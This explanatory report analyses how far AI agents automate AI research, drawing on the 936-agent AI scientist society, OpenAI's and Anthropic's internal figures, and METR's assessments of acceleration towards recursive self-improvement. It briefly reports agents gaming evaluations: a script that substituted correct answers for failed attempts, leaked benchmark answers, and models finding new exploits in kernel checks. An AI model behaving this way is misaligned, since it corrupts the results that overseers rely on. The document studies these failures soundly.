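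*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail an experiment that grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. The laboratories reported their own involvement and nobody fully verified it, according to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026). About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Each agent typically led one study from the literature review to publication (Times Higher Education, *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*). Most of the 936 studies trained or examined open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and all came with code and data.

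In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, or about 4 cents each. When referees read only the manuscript, their objections gave an editor almost no information about whether a flaw was still there. These referees objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those disclosed the weakness.

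Running the code was much more informative. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones (20%), so a referee's label of "major" or "minor" is a poor guide to whether a criticism overturns the conclusion. These are counts of criticisms, not papers, so they don't mean that half the studies were wrong.

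Reading the code without running it also helped. When the referees ran out of API credit and stopped working, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One script, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

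The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the papers without seeing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives these averages out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
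| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The rigour scores deserve little weight. The judges were AI systems that read only the text, and the journal's experience shows that such readers can miss a lot. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judge setups failed a basic check using text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

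A second comparison, of papers on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), found a much larger gap in novelty. Among the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies had not been selected in any such way.

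### Which checks can be handed over

Rerunning with new seeds and comparing methods at equal compute are the easiest checks to automate, because an ordinary program can enforce both. A person sets the number of runs and the time limit in advance, and the program reports every result. The program can also score the method on held-out questions, as long as the agent that developed the method never has access to them.

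Agents are well suited to searching training data for leaks and comparing a paper's code with its claims. The checking agent should preferably use a different model from the one that did the research, because alphaXiv's agents shared blind spots when they ran on the same model family. It can also list the method's components and rerun the tests with each one removed in turn. An agent can find the closest earlier papers, but a person should compare the new method with theirs if the claim of novelty matters.

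Model reviewers can also save computing time by filtering candidates before they are tested. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned the prompts of three reviewers to spot faulty kernels. Their accuracy was 82% for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, each measured on only 30 kernels. The system used the reviewers' votes to choose four of every eight kernels to run on a GPU. At that accuracy, the reviewers are useful for deciding what to test first but can't replace the test.

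Agents are less reliable at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts in the alphaXiv study that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. With five noisy runs of each version, a real half-point gain would often not be statistically significant, and an agent that reasons this way would discard it. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. They plotted one group of results as a "collapse" of self-improvement, when the results were thousands of rate-limit errors.

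A person also has to make sure that the test measures the right thing, because every automated check depends on it. KernelBench's developers recommend inspecting any high-scoring output by hand, even after all the available automated checks, because models find new exploits when the old ones are fixed. For a search over 64 candidates, that can mean reading only the winning candidate's code.

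## How much the laboratories have handed over, and whether it speeds them up

Checking a claimed improvement usually requires the code and the logs. Outsiders rarely get either for the largest models, so most of the evidence about automation at the leading laboratories comes from figures the laboratories publish about themselves. Some of these figures show how much of the work AI does, but that does not establish whether better models arrive sooner, because a laboratory can hand over most of its coding to AI and still speed up very little.

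### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company released on 18 November. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
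| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work makes an even bigger difference. In the next table, the figures for technical questions and environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
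| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The low figure for environments fits earlier results, in which about half of the environments that models generated were unusable at first.

The contrast between the 25% in the last row and AlphaEvolve's success with kernels may come from a difference in the tasks. AlphaEvolve could try thousands of versions of a short program and test each one automatically. A researcher's request to an agent probably involves a much larger system, and there may be no test the agent can use to check whether it has finished.

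### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI explained an earlier version of this measurement on 6 September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent classified researchers' requests as successes or failures, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was unknown or uncertain. It measured a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would take to do it.

Leaving out uncertain cases can make the measured success rate too high or too low. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear tasks gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

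A larger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the improvement. Suppose that researchers delegated 20 monitoring tasks and 80 requests for code that runs finished models in March, and 60 monitoring tasks and 40 code requests in October. At the success rates in the table above, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if agents had not improved at either kind of task.

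Changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the average success rate. According to the September report, agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring. These two have the highest success rates in the table, so their growth would raise the average. Researchers also began to hand over longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower it. OpenAI groups tasks by length, which corrects for some of the effect of harder tasks but not for the change in the kinds of work. Testing every new model on the same set of old requests would be a better measure.

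The agents have almost certainly improved, since much newer models were available in October than in March. But the true improvement could be much larger or smaller than the doubling from 23% to 46%.

### What OpenAI means by a "research intern"

In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

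The definition doesn't include a success rate. In October, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and the rate for tasks of several days is presumably lower. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The intern can therefore sometimes do such work with supervision, but the announcement doesn't promise that it will succeed if left alone for three days.

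People also still decide what to work on. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Usage, and what researchers would give up to keep it

In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of agent time a day at the company's list prices. By October the median was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For each researcher, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan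 casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

These figures measure the work that goes into research, not the results, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment still adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI surveyed its research staff on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. iXBT reports that 101 people took part.

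The headcount answer implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times (100 ÷ 60), since 60 people with agents would be as productive as 100 without them. This assumes that output grows in proportion to headcount and that researchers can accurately compare the two teams, and neither is certain. Still, 1.7 is much smaller than the growth in usage might suggest.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models had come from. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, though models had helped to implement them.

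Pre-training researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with important insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

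The answers rely on memory, and someone who talks to an agent all day may not remember who suggested what. Researchers also have professional reasons to claim an idea as their own. Credit can be hard to divide when one suggests a change to the other's idea, because an idea that didn't work before the change may owe most of its value to that change.

The post-training answers can be reconciled with Athanor, in which agents made all the research decisions for a small model. Those agents combined methods that people had already invented, so respondents asked about the core ideas would probably have credited people there too.

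Some of OpenAI's researchers said agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before scaling it up. One thought their own ability to recognise promising ideas was still better than the agents', but had no confidence that this would last.

### What Anthropic measures

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figure that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. This figure can overstate how much of the work Claude does. Suppose people write 100 lines of code for a project, and Claude writes another 400 for a part that a careful programmer could have written in 100. Claude has then written 80% of the code but done only half of the useful work. Writing the code may also have been a small part of the project.

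Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of all the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic says this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, which matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

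The index can rise very quickly because it counts only tasks that have reached level 4. For example, 100 equally large tasks might all start at level 3, where AI does large parts of the work but a person makes the decisions. If 26 of them move up to level 4, the index goes from zero to 26%, although AI was already doing much of the work. The increase shows that Claude now needs less direction on many tasks, but not that its contribution grew 26-fold.

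Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Newer models might rate Claude's abilities more generously or understand the tasks better. Having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings would show how much this matters.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages also don't show which company has automated more, because OpenAI measures successes among the tasks researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic measures a share of all its research work. Google has been less specific. Its executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its own successors.

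### Half of the work, ten times faster

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster training code can make a project, applies to a whole laboratory too. Suppose a new model takes 100 days of research. Half of that goes on writing code, and the other half on waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to do next. Agents then make the coding ten times faster:

| | Before | After |
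|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 days | 5 days |
| Everything else | 50 days | 50 days |
| Total | 100 days | 55 days |

The laboratory is now about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, it would be only twice as fast as before. To become three times as fast with the same agents, it would have to use them on about three-quarters of the work.

Everything else now takes up 91% of the time, up from 50%. OpenAI predicts this shift in its September report, which says the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

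A feedback loop could overcome some of these limits, because a better model may speed up the work on the next one. Suppose the first model takes six months to build and each new model shortens the automatable work on its successor by 20%. The outcome depends heavily on whether any part of the work stays slow:

| Model | All six months can be shortened | Three of the six months cannot |
|---|---|---|
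| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Fifth | 2.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Tenth | 0.8 months | 3.4 months |

Progress becomes explosive in the middle column, while in the last column it keeps speeding up but never reaches twice its starting pace. If each improvement is also harder to find than the last, both columns are too optimistic. Nobody knows which column is closer to reality, so evidence about the actual pace is valuable.

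### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. The pace of progress must double, so that one year brings what would have taken two without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy distinguishes doubling the pace from doubling researchers' productivity. As the example above shows, people can become ten times as productive at half of their work without doubling the pace.

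In August 2026, Anthropic reported that early signs suggested a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly sure that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then compared this public report with the private version. The private figures implied a factor of 1.97, so the public statement was literally true but gave little sign of how close the figure was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

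On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

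### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a faster pace comes from METR's second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's overall judgment that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

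METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As Rodriguez summarises the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, other causes, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls that figure very uncertain.

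If that is right, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Across METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, AI's effect would be between about 1.2 and 2.6 times, which runs from useful but unremarkable for a major new research tool to a historic change.

Agents can have an effect of this size without working alone. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. This fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks but researchers would give up many colleagues to keep the agents.

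### Why staff estimates are much higher

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the average estimate staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them quickly and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The two figures could both be right. If staff became 12 times as fast at half of what determines progress and no faster at the rest, overall progress would be 1.85 times as fast. This shows only that the figures are compatible, since nobody has measured which half the gain applies to.

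People can also misjudge their own speed. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers later estimated that AI had made them 20% more productive, but they were 19% slower with it, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. The tools were far weaker than current ones, so the slowdown is little evidence of AI's effect in 2026. The gap between the programmers' estimates and METR's measurements is still a good reason to distrust a quick poll.

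### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The size of the acceleration depends on where you divide the data into "before" and "after". When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published two versions of this calculation, which Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares:

| Where the faster period starts | Before, points a year | After, points a year | Ratio |
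|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second figure was so large because it rested on very few models and one big jump. In May, Todd reasonably concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. By October, METR had several more models, including three that Anthropic had not released. Those three matter because, with released models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was much the same before and after it.

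Adding unreleased models also helps explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Using the newest data makes sense because released models lag behind the research, but outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

METR raises two further doubts about its own estimate, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. This concern is serious because agents have done best on work with a clear score. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

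Even a real acceleration can have a cause other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress across the field, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. People had worked out how to train this new kind of model, so human ideas can speed up progress too. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but that AI explains most of it now.

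OpenAI's index results are the most interesting counter-evidence. According to iXBT, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. Epoch AI estimates an improvement of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and some of the difference may come from the choice of index, because OpenAI's models score higher on its version than on the original. The comparison could hide some acceleration because the two periods overlap, but it shows no sign of a doubling.

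There are several possible explanations. Anthropic may use agents more effectively, or it may have found better training methods for other reasons. OpenAI's heavy use of agents is also very recent, so the models that came out of that work may not be in the data yet. OpenAI also spent part of the summer dealing with security problems, and its response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to deploy. It will be hard to choose between these explanations until OpenAI lets an outside group examine its data, as METR examined Anthropic's.

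Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason it has stayed fast. The evidence for a full doubling is much weaker and comes from one company. In a reply to METR, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI makes the company's research faster but said the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

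### What Anthropic has done about it

METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. If METR is right, the loop is more likely to look like the middle column of the feedback table than the last column.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in a September essay to slow down improvements to its models. In a second essay on 30 November, he wrote that today's AI can't yet build its successor without people but may soon be able to. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

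It also now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to develop future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A rule like this restores some of the fixed time that automation removes. In the feedback example, such a wait would stop the tenth model from arriving 24 days after the ninth, at least if the ninth had to do much of the work.

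### What nobody reports

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from both METR reports, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

Even less is known about the industry as a whole. In October, Sarma and colleagues pointed out that nobody systematically reports how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated. OpenAI's November report gives partial information on the first and third, but it covers only OpenAI, which chose what to publish. OpenAI says it wants such reporting to be compulsory for all laboratories.

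Laboratories could collect better evidence without revealing their methods. They could log who proposed each change when it enters the code, instead of asking researchers months later. They could also run a larger version of METR's 2025 trial, choosing at random which projects may use the newest agents and comparing their progress after a month. This would be unpopular with researchers who say they would give up 40% of their team to keep those agents.
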